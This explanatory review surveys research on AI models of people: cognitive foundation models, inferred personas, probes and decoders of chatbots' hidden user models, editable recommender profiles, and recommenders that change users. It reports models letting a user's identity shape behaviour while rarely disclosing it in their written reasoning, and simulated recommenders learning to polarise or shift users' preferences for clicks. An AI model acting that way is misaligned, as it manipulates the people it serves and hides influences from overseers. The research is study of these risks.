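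Centaur beat Llama in only one of three studies of "atoms of confusion", small patterns of code that reliably mislead human readers. Lehmen and colleagues suggest that Centaur's training data may not represent the mental processes behind such mistakes well.

In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained 14 smaller models, with 135 million to 14 billion parameters, on the same data. For new participants in familiar experiments, size hardly mattered, and a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match their reproduction of Centaur. The eight models they focused on gave people's actual choices typical probabilities of 58–60%.

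The same eight models ranged from 36% to 45% on 18 experiments outside their training data, and the larger models were clearly better. Oh and Gobet also compared all 14 small models, each trained on ten million human choices, with a larger, 14-billion-parameter language model that had learned only from ordinary text. All 14 beat it on familiar experiments, but only three did on unfamiliar ones.

Adding participants also brought diminishing returns. For the largest model, the gain from doubling the data shrank from 0.016 to 0.008 over four doublings. Oh and Gobet kept all 160 experiments in every version of the data, so they couldn't measure the effect of adding new kinds of experiment. They think new kinds of experiment would probably help more than additional participants.

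### Removing the instructions

A model can also predict well for the wrong reasons. Someone who has pressed the same key ten times will probably press it again, whatever the experiment is about. Oh and Gobet describe two 2025 studies critical of Centaur, one by Xie and Zhu and the other by Liu and Ding. Centaur kept most of its accuracy when the critics removed the task instructions or left only the record of past choices. However, each study covered only four experiments.

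Oh and Gobet ran a larger test on eight of their own models and analysed 27 experiments. They measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing remained when they removed information:

retention = (ln k − penalty with information removed) / (ln k − penalty with full text)

Here k is the number of possible responses and ln k is the penalty for guessing at random.

| What the model received | Retention |
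|---|---|
| Full text | 100% |
| No instructions | 84% |
| Generic phrases such as "a shape" or "some points" in place of what participants saw and won, and minimal instructions | −12% |
| Only past choices, and minimal instructions | −26% |

A negative figure means the model did worse than guessing. In most experiments, these models clearly use what participants saw and how their choices turned out, rather than merely continuing a sequence of key presses. Shuffling the earlier trials barely changed their predictions in a task where the order was irrelevant, but changed them in a task where each offer depended on the previous answer.

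Removing the instructions makes predictions only slightly worse, which is a worrying sign for how well the model will predict in new situations. If an experimenter tells people to avoid points instead of collecting them, they can change their behaviour on the next trial. A model that hardly uses instructions may keep predicting the old behaviour until its input includes several of their new choices.

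### Behaviour without cognition

Other critics accept that Centaur predicts well but deny that it is a model of the mind. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, call it a step towards a "unified model of behavior *sans* cognition". A theory of the mind rules out some behaviour. No serious theory allows memories of events to become easier to recall as time passes, but Centaur could learn to predict this pattern if its data contained it. And if Centaur's predictions failed, nobody would know which claim about the mind to give up.

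A follow-up, *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2026), argues that Centaur's 160 experiments are all the same task for the model. Human participants choose between slot machines in one experiment and memorise items in another, but Centaur always reads the start of a story about a participant and predicts how it continues. This argument defines a task partly by the procedure used to carry it out, so any system that works by predicting text would count as doing only one task, however accurate it was. That is a good objection to calling Centaur a theory of thought, but it doesn't show that Centaur's forecasts will fail.

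Centaur's lack of a mechanism still matters in new situations. Prospect theory explains why its predictions should carry over to unfamiliar prizes, whereas Centaur's users can only cite its past successes. Orr and colleagues (2025) recommend using Centaur where mistakes do little harm and conditions are stable.

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, question how much Centaur gained from training on human choices. They gave five general-purpose language models, with no special training, a description of a well-known experiment in which people make two linked choices per round. The models' fit to 300 human decisions was close to Centaur's, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. A description of the task may therefore sometimes replace a large amount of data, though the models' training data may already have included a lot about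 such a famous experiment.

### Personas inferred from shopping

Written accounts of a person improved LongNAP's forecasts of phone use. In *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) built such accounts from recordings of people shopping on Amazon. For each click, a language model works out what else the shopper could have chosen, then proposes beliefs that would explain the choice. For example, someone who picks a decorative air freshener over plainer ones might value "subtle luxury". The system keeps up to 50 varied beliefs and writes seven different personas that could explain them.

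In the main test, a language model received a shopping session up to some point and had to predict the shopper's exact next action. It had either no persona, the highest-rated inferred persona, or a persona based on the shopper's interview and survey answers.

| Persona | Correct with Claude Opus 4.6 | Correct with Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.1% | 9.1% |
| From interviews and surveys | 17.1% | 8.8% |
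| Inferred from behaviour | 25.7% | 11.8% |

In Chen and colleagues' results, inferred personas improved predictions compared with using no persona, but interview-based personas made exact predictions slightly worse with both models. This contradicts their claim that both kinds of persona are better than none. With Opus, the inferred personas led to about 65 more correct predictions out of 985, but those 985 actions came from only 15 people.

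Some personas may also have contained the answers, because Chen's team doesn't describe separating the sessions used to build them from those used in the next-action test. For a different test, the team built personas from 70% of each person's sessions and made predictions about the rest. Chen and colleagues add that the format may explain part of the gain, since the inferred personas describe specific shopping decisions much like the ones the model had to predict.

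The test with separate sessions gave a more modest result. The system had to predict which of 11 product categories each of 27 people would shop for. By the standard measure of accuracy, using the personas only tied with asking the same language model to reason step by step about the raw records. The personas were better at ranking the categories, with at least one of their top three right for all 27 people, compared with 24 for the best alternatives.

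The personas were of little use for estimating personality. Averaged over the seven versions, the system's estimates of 46 people's traits were closer to their questionnaire scores than published population averages were. But using the average score of those 46 people as the estimate for everyone would have been more accurate still. When the language model relied on a single persona, it tended to stereotype, for example by treating every careful shopper as an anxious introvert.

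Chen and colleagues hope that personas will carry over to entirely different settings. They used some to arrange the screens of a banking app for a headset, but they haven't yet tested that app against one made without personas. Their evidence is therefore limited to further shopping by the same people, which is only slightly different from the original situation.

### How much past behaviour can settle

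In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derived a limit on how well any method can predict what an AI system will do after its environment changes. They make the task as easy as they reasonably can by assuming that the system always chooses the action it expects to work best, that its expectations about the effects of its actions are correct in its familiar environment, and that the observer knows what happens there after every action.

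Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments whose effects are related to blood pressure. It moves to a clinic where patients also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Suppose that, whichever treatment patients had received before, a share q of them already had the blood pressure that the drug produces. Among those patients, treatment A worked for 90% and treatment B for 40%. The records don't show how the other patients would have done at that blood pressure, so the AI's internal model might predict anything from complete failure to complete success for them. The observer can therefore say only that

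expected success of A ≥ 0.9q

expected success of B ≤ 0.4q + (1 − q)

The observer can rule out B only if the lower limit for A exceeds the upper limit for B, which happens only when q is more than two thirds. If q is one half, A could be as low as 45% and B as high as 70%, so the observer can't tell which the AI will choose. In the paper's own example, the observer can't rule out either treatment.

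Bellot and colleagues prove that these limits are exact. If the condition fails for an action, some internal model fits all the records and makes that action the best choice. A larger predictor trained on the same records can't remove the uncertainty. A firmer prediction requires records from the new conditions or an assumption about how the parts of the environment affect each other.

People are harder to predict than this idealised system because they can be misinformed and don't always choose what they think is best. Allowing for either possibility adds explanations that fit the records, so it can only widen the limits.

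### Which kind of change favours structure

Structure helps most when people face unfamiliar choices but still choose in the same way as before. On the redesigned page with three lectures and one clip, a cognitive model can predict the viewer's choice by combining how much she values each video with how strong her impulse is. The output of a predictor trained only on the old page would be a guess. Any advantage depends on the structure being roughly right, because Skalse and Abate's theorems show that a small error in a model's assumptions can cause large errors after a change.

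When the choices stay the same but the person changes, a cognitive model's structure gives it no such advantage. If it has no data on the viewer's new job, it will keep predicting that she watches clips at 11 pm, and so will the predictor. Both need recent data, and once they have it, the predictor will probably fit her new habits slightly better because it is more flexible, as the black boxes did within a single group of participants.

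A large platform can often collect data on an unfamiliar choice, for instance by trying a redesigned page on a small share of its users for a week. Direct prediction is then hard to beat. Explicitly representing people remains most valuable where such a trial is impossible or dangerous, or where the system would never try the new action on its own. The black-box car, for example, would have had to pull out in front of a human driver to learn that the driver would make room for it.

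## Whether anyone can read and correct what a system holds about a person

Suppose the late-night viewer wants to find out why the service keeps offering her clips, and to make it stop. Supporters of explicit user models say that she could look up her entry and correct it, whereas a predictor's knowledge of her is spread through a network that nobody can read. This argument relies on three properties that don't always go together:

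- A description of a person is readable if people can understand it.
- It is faithful if it matches what the system uses when it decides how to treat the person.
- It is correctable if editing it changes the system's behaviour in the way the person intended.

If a video service shows a user the words "short comedy clips" but ranks videos from her viewing log, the description is readable but doesn't reflect what the system uses, so deleting it won't change the ranking. A taste vector directly affects the ranking, but its separate numbers have no fixed meaning because the axes can be rotated without changing the ranking. Even a description that accurately reflects what the system holds may be wrong about the user, because the system may be wrong about her.

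Researchers have tried to make predictors readable too, mostly by looking for hidden user models inside chatbots.

### Reading traits from a chatbot's activity

As a language model processes a conversation, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. A typical probe takes one such list, h, and computes

score = w · h + b

where the weights w and the constant b come from training on conversations with users whose traits the researchers know. A high score might mean "over 60" and a low one "under 60".

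In 2024, Yida Chen and colleagues trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat, an open chatbot, with 94–98% accuracy. They displayed the probes' readings on a dashboard beside the chat, where users could watch the readings change and alter them. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) reports that the dashboard helped participants notice biased behaviour and feel more in control.

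A reading probe's high accuracy doesn't show that the chatbot had formed a view of its user. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained a classifier that only counted short sequences in the conversation text and had no access to the chatbot's activations. The classifier was right 92–98% of the time, and the accuracy of each of the dashboard's reading probes fell within its margin of error. It did just as well when given only the user's messages.

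The conversations were role-played and written to reveal the trait. If someone mentions a pension and grandchildren, a reader can guess their age from those words alone. The activations carry traces of the words, so a probe can learn to detect "grandchildren" even if the chatbot never infers anything about age. Garg concludes that the published accuracies don't show whether the chatbot has a user model.

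Garg's general method places each probe's score between a floor, which is what simple features of the text can predict, and a ceiling, which is what the full text could predict:

share of headroom = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Some well-known claims pass this test. Probes trained to recognise true statements about which of two numbers is larger or smaller were also 97% accurate on statements about Spanish–English translations. A text classifier trained and tested in the same way scored 49%, no better than chance. With that score as the floor and 1 as the ceiling, the share is (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.94. For user traits, a floor of 0.96 and a probe score of 0.97 would give a share of 0.25, but the floor is too uncertain for a gap of 0.01 to mean much.

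The text classifier's accuracy fell to 76–90% when Garg trained it on conversations generated by one chatbot and tested it on conversations from another. A probe whose accuracy stayed near 95% in the same test would be better evidence that the chatbot represents its user.

Probes trained on artificial conversations can also do much worse on real ones. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained probes on messages that began with a planted cue about the user. The probes scored 0.99 on similar messages, where 1 is perfect, but only 0.43 on real conversations at reading what the same language model would say about the user. Probes trained on real conversations scored 0.70 on similar conversations and 0.72 on the planted cues. A dashboard that scores nearly perfectly in laboratory tests may therefore often be wrong in ordinary use.

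### Why changing the activations is a stronger test

A pattern that only records which words the user typed might not affect the model's behaviour. If researchers change the pattern and the model then treats the user differently, the pattern must affect its behaviour. A classifier given only the user's text couldn't predict this change, because the text stays the same.

Holmov and colleagues' method, Belief Self-Distillation (BSD), looks for a small set of numbers that passes this test. They use "belief" for the probabilities a model gives when asked multiple-choice questions about its user, such as whether the user's income is low, middle or high. They asked about 13 attributes, including gender, education, mood and trust in AI, and varied the wording of the questions and the order of the answers.

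The method uses two identical copies of the model, called the teacher and the student, and leaves both unchanged during training:

1. The teacher reads a conversation, which produces a list of activations h.
2. A table of numbers A, the read map, compresses h to 128 numbers, v = Ah. In the models tested, this is a 32-fold compression.
3. The student sees a question about the user but not the conversation. A second table B, the write map, adds Bv to the student's activations.
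4. Training adjusts A and B until the student's answers match those the model gives when it has read the conversation.

The penalty for a mismatch is

Σ b × ln(b / b̂)

where b is the probability the model gives an answer after reading the conversation and b̂ is the student's probability. If the model gives 80% to middle income and 20% to low, and the student gives 50% to each, the penalty is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.19. It is zero when the two agree. The student has no other source of information about this user, so whatever it needs must pass through the 128 numbers.

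To change a belief, such as one about income, the researchers averaged v separately over users the model represents as middle-income and low-income, then added the difference to the model's activations through B. They tested 86 such changes on 50 conversations each. On Llama-3.1-8B, this flipped 78% of the model's answers. Ordinary steering, which computes the difference from uncompressed activations, flipped 21%, and adding a random vector of the same size flipped 13%.

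These results are much better evidence of a user model than a probe's accuracy. But the comparison with ordinary steering somewhat favours BSD, because BSD was trained on the same type of question used in the test. Its advantage over ordinary steering was smaller on two other models, at 23% and 13%, and random pushes changed 27% of the answers from one of them. Holmov and colleagues also show that the changes can carry over to free writing, but they give only examples, such as a change to a story's protagonist or a film recommendation.

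When the researchers changed one attribute in Llama, an average of 37% of the answers about the other twelve also changed. Some of this may reflect real associations, such as the one between income and education. Even so, a user who corrected the chatbot's guess about her income would be annoyed to find that its guess about her politics had changed too.

BSD can also reveal a model's default description of a user when it has little information about them. In all three models, the average user vector corresponded to a European man with a middle income, no strong politics and a neutral mood, although the models' confidence was high only for his lack of harmful intent. Holmov and colleagues suggest that this default reflects the conversations they used. They also found that a model's inference about a user's intentions affects which requests it refuses, so these hidden descriptions matter for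 safety as well as personalisation.

The method finds only the attributes its designers ask about. If they don't include one for late-night impulses, the 128 numbers may not contain one. The method also requires access to the model's activations, so users of a commercial chatbot can't apply it themselves and would depend on the developer to show them the result.

### Asking the model instead

Asking a chatbot what it thinks of its user, or reading the reasoning it writes before it answers, would be simpler, but models don't reliably disclose this information. In *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave two recent Claude models the identities of 280 real and invented users. When the user was a prominent AI researcher, the models behaved slightly differently on average. For example, their stated confidence that they would act as they said fell by 1.4 percentage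 points. The shifts were much larger for a few individuals. But the models mentioned recognising the user in their reasoning in only 118 of 14,066 runs, or 0.84%.

Zhong and colleagues could see only summaries of this reasoning, which may omit some mentions of the user's identity. They also tested 24 models from six families using one well-known researcher's name. An older model, GLM-4.6, mentioned the user's identity in 64% of its reasoning, while the latest GPT and Claude models did so less than 3% of the time. The name still affected the newer models' behaviour, so written reasoning has become less reliable evidence of how models treat particular people.

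Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) proposed training one language model to answer questions in ordinary language about another model's activations. They called the task LatentQA and the trained model a decoder. Its appeal over a probe is that a person can ask it about anything, including traits for which nobody has trained a classifier.

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation Transluce built such decoders for user models in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*. They needed examples where they knew what the model had inferred, so they used what they call revealed beliefs. If someone asks where to renew a driving licence and the model names an office in Tokyo, it has treated the person as living in Japan, regardless of how it would answer if asked where they live.

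Each training example began with an instruction that revealed a trait of the user, such as exercising a few times a month. The user then asked a question for which the trait was relevant, such as how many calories to eat. The team kept only the examples in which the model's reply fitted the trait. The decoder received the activations from the question but not from the instruction, so it couldn't copy the answer.

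They tested the decoders on real conversations from PRISM, the dataset behind the LoRe result on taste vectors. For Llama-3.1-8B, the decoder identified users' gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% for asking the model. It matched the model's revealed belief more often, 73% of the time. A faithful decoder should match that belief even when the model is wrong about the user, but this one still missed more than a quarter of cases. On a larger, 70-billion-parameter Llama, asking worked at most 26% of the time and the decoder worked 47% of the time, which is no better than choosing male or female at random.

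### Readings that change when behaviour doesn't

Choi and colleagues also used the decoders to correct the model. They adjusted the activations in small steps until the decoder's output changed, for example from "Switzerland" to "Lebanon", and then checked whether the model's replies changed too. The replies changed when the decoder was connected to every layer of the model. A decoder connected only to a middle layer was about as accurate at reading traits, but adjusting the activations to change its output had little effect on the model's behaviour.

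On a dashboard built with the second decoder, a user could change her country and see the new one displayed, but still get the same advice. The display would have matched what the system held about her fairly well until she edited it, and then it would have misled her. A developer who tested only how accurately the decoder reads what the system holds would miss this fault.

Suppose, for example, that a model's activations include two numbers that differ between novice and expert users. The first is 10 higher for experts but also varies a lot for other reasons, while the second is only 0.1 higher but hardly varies otherwise. A probe trained to classify users as novices or experts will rely mostly on the second number. If the model's replies depend only on the first, increasing the second will change the probe's reading but not the replies.

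Bajwa and Poesio tested whether the direction in Llama-3.1-8B's activations that best detects a property is also the best one for changing behaviour. They compared logistic regression, which finds the direction that best separates two sets of examples, with subtracting the average of one set from the average of the other. For deception and awareness of high stakes, logistic regression was better at detecting the property and the difference of averages was better at changing behaviour. For sycophancy, the pattern reversed. They didn't study user traits, but their results suggest that developers must test reading and correction separately for each trait.

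Later tools produce fuller descriptions. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) makes the decoder answer from a short list of concepts, so people can check where an answer came from. It answered questions more accurately than a LatentQA decoder without such a list and could identify user attributes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, 2026) removed the need for labelled examples. One copy of a model describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that bring the rebuilt activation closer to the original.

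These descriptions helped Anthropic trace a fault in an early version of its model Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred from weak cues that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with replies still in the original language.

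The descriptions can also include false details, such as naming a king whom the text doesn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right and that claims repeated across neighbouring words are more likely to be true. They also edited a description produced when Claude was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", replacing every reference to the rabbit with a reference to a mouse, and converted the edited text back into activations. The rhyme changed about half the time. Their method therefore gives engineers good leads, but a user who edited a sentence about herself couldn't count on the edit working.

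### Do a model's guesses about people fit together?

A cognitive model of a person has to connect their beliefs and desires to their actions, as well as list their traits. Psychologists call the human ability to make this connection theory of mind. If a language model has this ability, it should use the same account of people both to predict actions from desires and to infer desires from actions. Correction would then be more useful, because correcting one desire would change every prediction that depends on it.

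*GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model in 2024, with a simple story. A man stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket about fifty steps away. Each holds apples, oranges or both. He has beliefs, possibly wrong, about what each contains, and he likes one or both kinds of fruit. For all 243 combinations of contents, beliefs and preferences, the researchers asked GPT-4o which container he would open.

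GPT-4o's answers matched the rule of a rational person who weighs desires, beliefs and the walk better than any other rule tested. The rational choice is the nearby box 85% of the time, which makes this match less impressive, but the answers also fit the rational rule better than a rule that always picks the nearby box.

The researchers then changed the story without changing its logic. Film genres replaced the fruit, and a visitor to a film festival could see one film in 5 minutes or another in 90. A model with a general account of people should give corresponding answers in both stories. The correlation between GPT-4o's answers in the two stories was 0.78 for inferred beliefs, but only 0.48 for predicted actions and 0.18 for inferred desires.

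The last test compared GPT-4o's inferences with its own predictions, so it could have passed with an account of people quite unlike a human one. Suppose the man believes the box holds apples and the basket oranges. Suppose also that a model gives him a 90% chance of walking to the basket if he likes only oranges, 8% if he likes both fruits and 2% if he likes only apples. If all three desires were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule says that once he walks to the basket, there is a

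0.90 / (0.90 + 0.08 + 0.02) = 90%

chance that he likes only oranges. If the same model, asked directly, says he probably likes both, then its inference doesn't fit its predictions.

GPT-4o's inferences mostly failed to fit. *Large Language Models Show No Coherence Across Different Theory of Mind Tasks* (Muchovej, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, reports film-story correlations of 0.57 for desires, 0.03 for beliefs and 0.13 when GPT-4o had to infer both. There was no positive correlation in the fruit story.

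Under a more lenient test, an inferred desire or belief only had to lead to the observed action according to GPT-4o's own predictions. In the film story, the inferences passed 81–89% of the time. This suggests that the model's predictions and inferences are loosely compatible even though their probabilities disagree, whereas Muchovej and colleagues conclude that they are unrelated. The researchers tested one version of GPT-4o, in November 2024. They expect other language models to behave similarly, but models have improved so much since then that whether they do is an open question again.

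*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) examines how models, mainly Qwen2.5-14B, internally process stories in which someone holds a false belief. One group of components tracks whether a representation differs from the current state of the world, and another retrieves the answer. The same pattern appeared in problems about out-of-date photographs, which involve no one's point of view, and in problems that don't use natural language. A model may therefore reason correctly about a user's mistaken belief without components dedicated to reasoning about minds, which would make that reasoning harder for an auditor to find and correct.

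### Editing a written profile

These difficulties make a profile in ordinary language look attractive. Ramos and colleagues proposed a design in 2024 in which a language model writes a short summary of a person's tastes from their past reviews. A second model receives only the summary and the name of a film or hotel, and predicts the person's rating from 1 to 5. Someone who no longer likes romantic comedies can delete the sentence about them from the summary, and the next predictions will use the edited version.

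This seems to guarantee that the profile is faithful, because the second model has no other information about the person. Mamie and van den Bergh (2026) tested whether it works in *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* and confirmed that the profiles predict ratings almost as well as matrix factorization. On Amazon film reviews, the typical error was 0.95 stars with the profiles and 0.93 with matrix factorization.

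They then wrote a profile for someone who likes romantic comedies and edited it to make crime and mystery thrillers the person's favourite genre. The recommender rated the same 330 films using each version.

| Films | Average predicted rating before the edit | Change in rating | Change in average position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romance | 4.10 | +0.06 | None |
| Action | 4.01 | +0.07 | Down 3.9 places |
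| Crime | 4.00 | +0.09 | Up 3.9 places |

The predicted ratings rose for every genre, and the differences between genres were small enough to be due to chance. Crime films made up 28% of the top 50 before the edit and 30% after it. A person who made this change would see nearly the same list as before.

The edit did change the recommender's internal representation of the profile. Mamie and van den Bergh then changed that representation directly, until the probability a probe assigned to crime rose from 6% to 100%. This rise was partly guaranteed, because they had pushed the activations in the direction the probe measures. But the average position of crime films moved by no more than 0.2 places out of 330.

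The representations also formed groups that would be easy to label as types of viewer. The researchers compared these groups with the most common genre among the films each of 1,500 people had reviewed, and found that they matched no better than chance. The groups reflected the wording of the profiles, so a label such as "crime fan" would have described how a person's profile was written rather than their taste in films.

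The profile worked mostly as what matrix factorization calls a user bias, which raises or lowers all of a user's predicted ratings equally and so can't change the order of the films. The match between a profile and a film accounted for only 16% of the variation in predicted ratings even when the recommender also received a description of the film, and for 4% when it didn't. As Mamie and van den Bergh put it, users could control how generously the system modelled them but not what it recommended.

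They trace the problem to the training data. Each example is a film that the person chose to watch and then reviewed, so the data include no crime fan's review of a romance that the fan would have avoided. The recommender can predict ratings well by learning which people rate generously and which films their viewers tend to like.

A further test supports this explanation. For each of 200 people, several recommenders ranked 100 films, one that the person had liked and 99 that the person had never reviewed. On average, matrix factorization trained to rank films placed the liked film above 81% of the others. The figure was 55% for matrix factorization trained to predict ratings and 51–54% for the written profiles, where chance would give 50%. Ranking films by popularity gave 70%. Changing the training objective therefore made taste vectors much better at ranking, and it might do the same for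 written profiles. Mamie and van den Bergh recommend trying this but haven't yet done so.

Their result concerns one design, and a more capable language model might connect "crime thrillers" with crime films without special training. LongNAP, the predictor of phone use, did rely on its written notes, but this doesn't show that someone who deleted a note about procrastination would get the change they wanted. Users of the video platform could confirm that a written description matched their viewing, but they couldn't tell whether the platform's recommendations depended on it.

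A company can test whether editing a profile works by changing a sample of profiles itself, then checking how many recommendations change, whether they change in the right direction, and whether unrelated ones stay the same. The same test works for a hidden user model that engineers can alter. Reading that model accurately does not guarantee that it will pass, as the decoder connected to a middle layer showed.

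Some corrections can be made outside the network. If the late-night viewer writes that she wants no clips after 11 pm, an ordinary program can check the time and the type of each video and remove the clips after the predictor has ranked them. She can read the rule, and it works regardless of what the network has inferred about her. The program couldn't enforce a request for videos she won't regret, because someone would first have to work out which videos those are.

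## Whether systems that optimise people's responses change the people

What a service shows people affects what they come to want, so a service that profits from their responses could do better by changing the people, for instance by making them easier to please. In the late-night viewer example so far, her tastes have been fixed and the systems serving her have tried to learn them.

Kumar and Garrabrant traced this danger to modelling people, which they thought was close to manipulating them. The experiments below suggest that it comes more from what designers set a system to optimise. In simulations, systems with no description of anyone's opinions learned to manipulate users because doing so raised the systems' scores. Information about users still helped a system choose whom to manipulate.

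### How a longer horizon rewards influence

Suppose a video service recommends one video each evening and earns 1 point if the user watches it. A new user has a 60% chance of watching a recommended documentary and a 50% chance of watching a recommended gossip video. But recommending a gossip video makes him curious about the people in it, so the next evening he has a 90% chance of watching a gossip video if the service recommends one.

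| Recommendations | Evening 1 | Evening 2 | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary both times | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Gossip both times | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

A system that maximises tonight's points recommends the documentary on both evenings. One that maximises the two-evening total recommends gossip, which earns 0.1 points less tonight but 0.3 more tomorrow. Changing the user's tastes earns this system the most points, even though its objective doesn't include them.

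A system's horizon is the number of steps over which it adds up its reward. A shorter horizon removes the incentive in this example but can create others. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of clickbait, which attracts clicks now and erodes users' trust in later recommendations. A system that counts only the next click will keep showing clickbait, while one with a longer horizon can learn to stop. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

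A behaviour predictor isn't rewarded when the user watches a video, but changing him could still improve its score. If its forecasts affect what he sees, they could help get him hooked on gossip, which would make him more predictable. On the −log p scale, the average penalty for a correct forecast falls from 0.67 when the probability is 0.6 to 0.33 when it is 0.9. Ordinary training gives the predictor no direct incentive to change him, since each adjustment only improves the fit to a recorded response.

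### How retraining can restore the incentive

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether this protection still works when a second layer of training is added. In population-based training, a program trains many versions of a model at once. It periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and slightly varies the settings. Suppose the video service compares its versions by their results on the second evening. Versions that began with gossip score 0.9 and the others score 0.6. The gossip versions therefore spread, even if each version's own training rewards only tonight's result.

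In one of their tests, a program had to predict two random numbers that average zero, so the most accurate prediction for both was zero. But if the program predicted more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stopped varying in the next round and became easy to predict. In another test, an agent played a form of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting earned 0.5 more in the current round, while cooperating earned 1 more in the next. An agent that maximises only its current-round reward should defect.

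With ordinary training, the programs almost never made a sacrifice for a later round. With population-based training and a large population, they often did.

A second layer of training wasn't always necessary. Krueger and his co-authors also tried Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action from experience, and set it to ignore future rewards. It still cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. When the agent cooperated, it had usually cooperated in the previous round too, so its data made cooperation look more rewarding than it was. An algorithm that learns from the effects of its own behaviour can therefore act as if it were planning ahead.

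The team then built a toy news service. Recommending an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw became less likely to return. The recommender was trained only to predict which article each user would click. Over 20 trials, population-based training made its predictions more accurate, but also made users' interests change faster and further. Within a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of user.

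Some of this drift also occurred with ordinary training, because the researchers had built it into the simulation. When the two methods were equally accurate, population-based training caused more drift only above 60% accuracy. Even so, the experiment shows that training a recommender only to predict does not guarantee that it will leave its users unchanged. A company that tests several versions on live users and keeps the most successful one applies similar selection, though probably over fewer rounds.

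Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy that needs no model of people. They rotated the versions between separate copies of the environment, so that when one version changed its users, another version got the benefit. This mostly removed the problem in the two simple tests, but it didn't work well in the news service.

### Polarising users to earn more clicks

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) uses the term "user tampering" for when a recommender manipulates users' opinions to increase their long-term engagement. The paper simulates a recommender whose objective is to get as many clicks as possible from a user over 30 recommendations, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source.

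The five simulated users ranged from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. At first, the strongly left-wing user clicked on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed, based on studies of social media, that seeing articles from the opposing side makes partisan users more likely to click on their own side's articles, up to a limit of 75%. The recommender had data only on how many articles of each kind it had shown and how many the user had clicked, and no description of anyone's opinions.

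It learned to treat left-wing users as follows:

- In roughly the first quarter of the session, it recommended mostly left-wing and centrist articles, and the user's clicks revealed their leaning.
- In the second quarter, it recommended mostly right-wing articles, which the user rarely clicked.
- In the second half, it recommended mostly left-wing articles, which the user was now more likely to click.

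It did the reverse with right-wing users, but it did not try to polarise the centrist, for whom no such effect was built in. It also used the same strategy on four kinds of user that were not in its training.

The strategy gained few extra clicks. If the recommender showed the strongly left-wing user only left-wing articles, it could expect 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. If it used 15 recommendations with a 10% chance of a click to raise the user's chance of clicking to the 75% limit, it could expect 1.5 clicks from those and 11.25 from the other 15, or 12.75 in total. Kasirzadeh and Evans also tested a simple rule that recommends at random for the first third of the session and then sticks with the most successful source. It got about as many clicks as the learned strategy.

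They find it worrying that training repeatedly produced the polarising strategy when a much less manipulative one was almost as good. The same result suggests that a platform might lose very little if manipulation were forbidden. But they built polarisation into the simulation, so the result shows only that a recommender can find and use such an effect, not that real readers would respond this way.

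### Penalising changes in preferences

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose estimating a recommender's influence before anyone uses it:

1. Collect records of what users saw and chose.
2. Train a network to estimate each user's next preferences from these records. The method assumes that people choose by a form of the Boltzmann rule, and training adjusts the estimates until the choices they predict match the real ones.
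3. Use the network to simulate how users' preferences would develop under a new recommender.
4. Compare the result with a baseline.

They use two baselines. One is the user's initial preferences. The other is the preferences the user would develop if the recommendations were random, which stands in for life without a recommender. The penalised system values each chosen item three times and maximises the sum:

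value now + value under initial preferences + value under baseline preferences

If the documentary viewer's tastes would otherwise have stayed the same, two evenings of documentaries score 1.2 + 1.2 + 1.2 = 3.6. Two evenings of gossip score 1.4 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 3.4, so the system recommends documentaries.

Carroll's team tested whether recommenders change people's preferences, using simulated users who tended to adopt preferences that were easier to satisfy. Some preferences also made the users' choices less random, so a recommender could perform better by pushing users towards them.

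| Recommender | Value now | Value under initial preferences | Value under baseline preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short horizon, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender without a penalty scored highest when users' choices were valued by their current preferences, but those choices had no value by their original preferences. Adding the penalty reduced the value by current preferences by about 30% and raised the sum of the three values from 6.33 to 16.05. The short-horizon recommender also shifted preferences, though less.

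The penalty discourages even changes that people would welcome, such as becoming interested in a new subject. Random recommendations are also a poor substitute for ordinary life.

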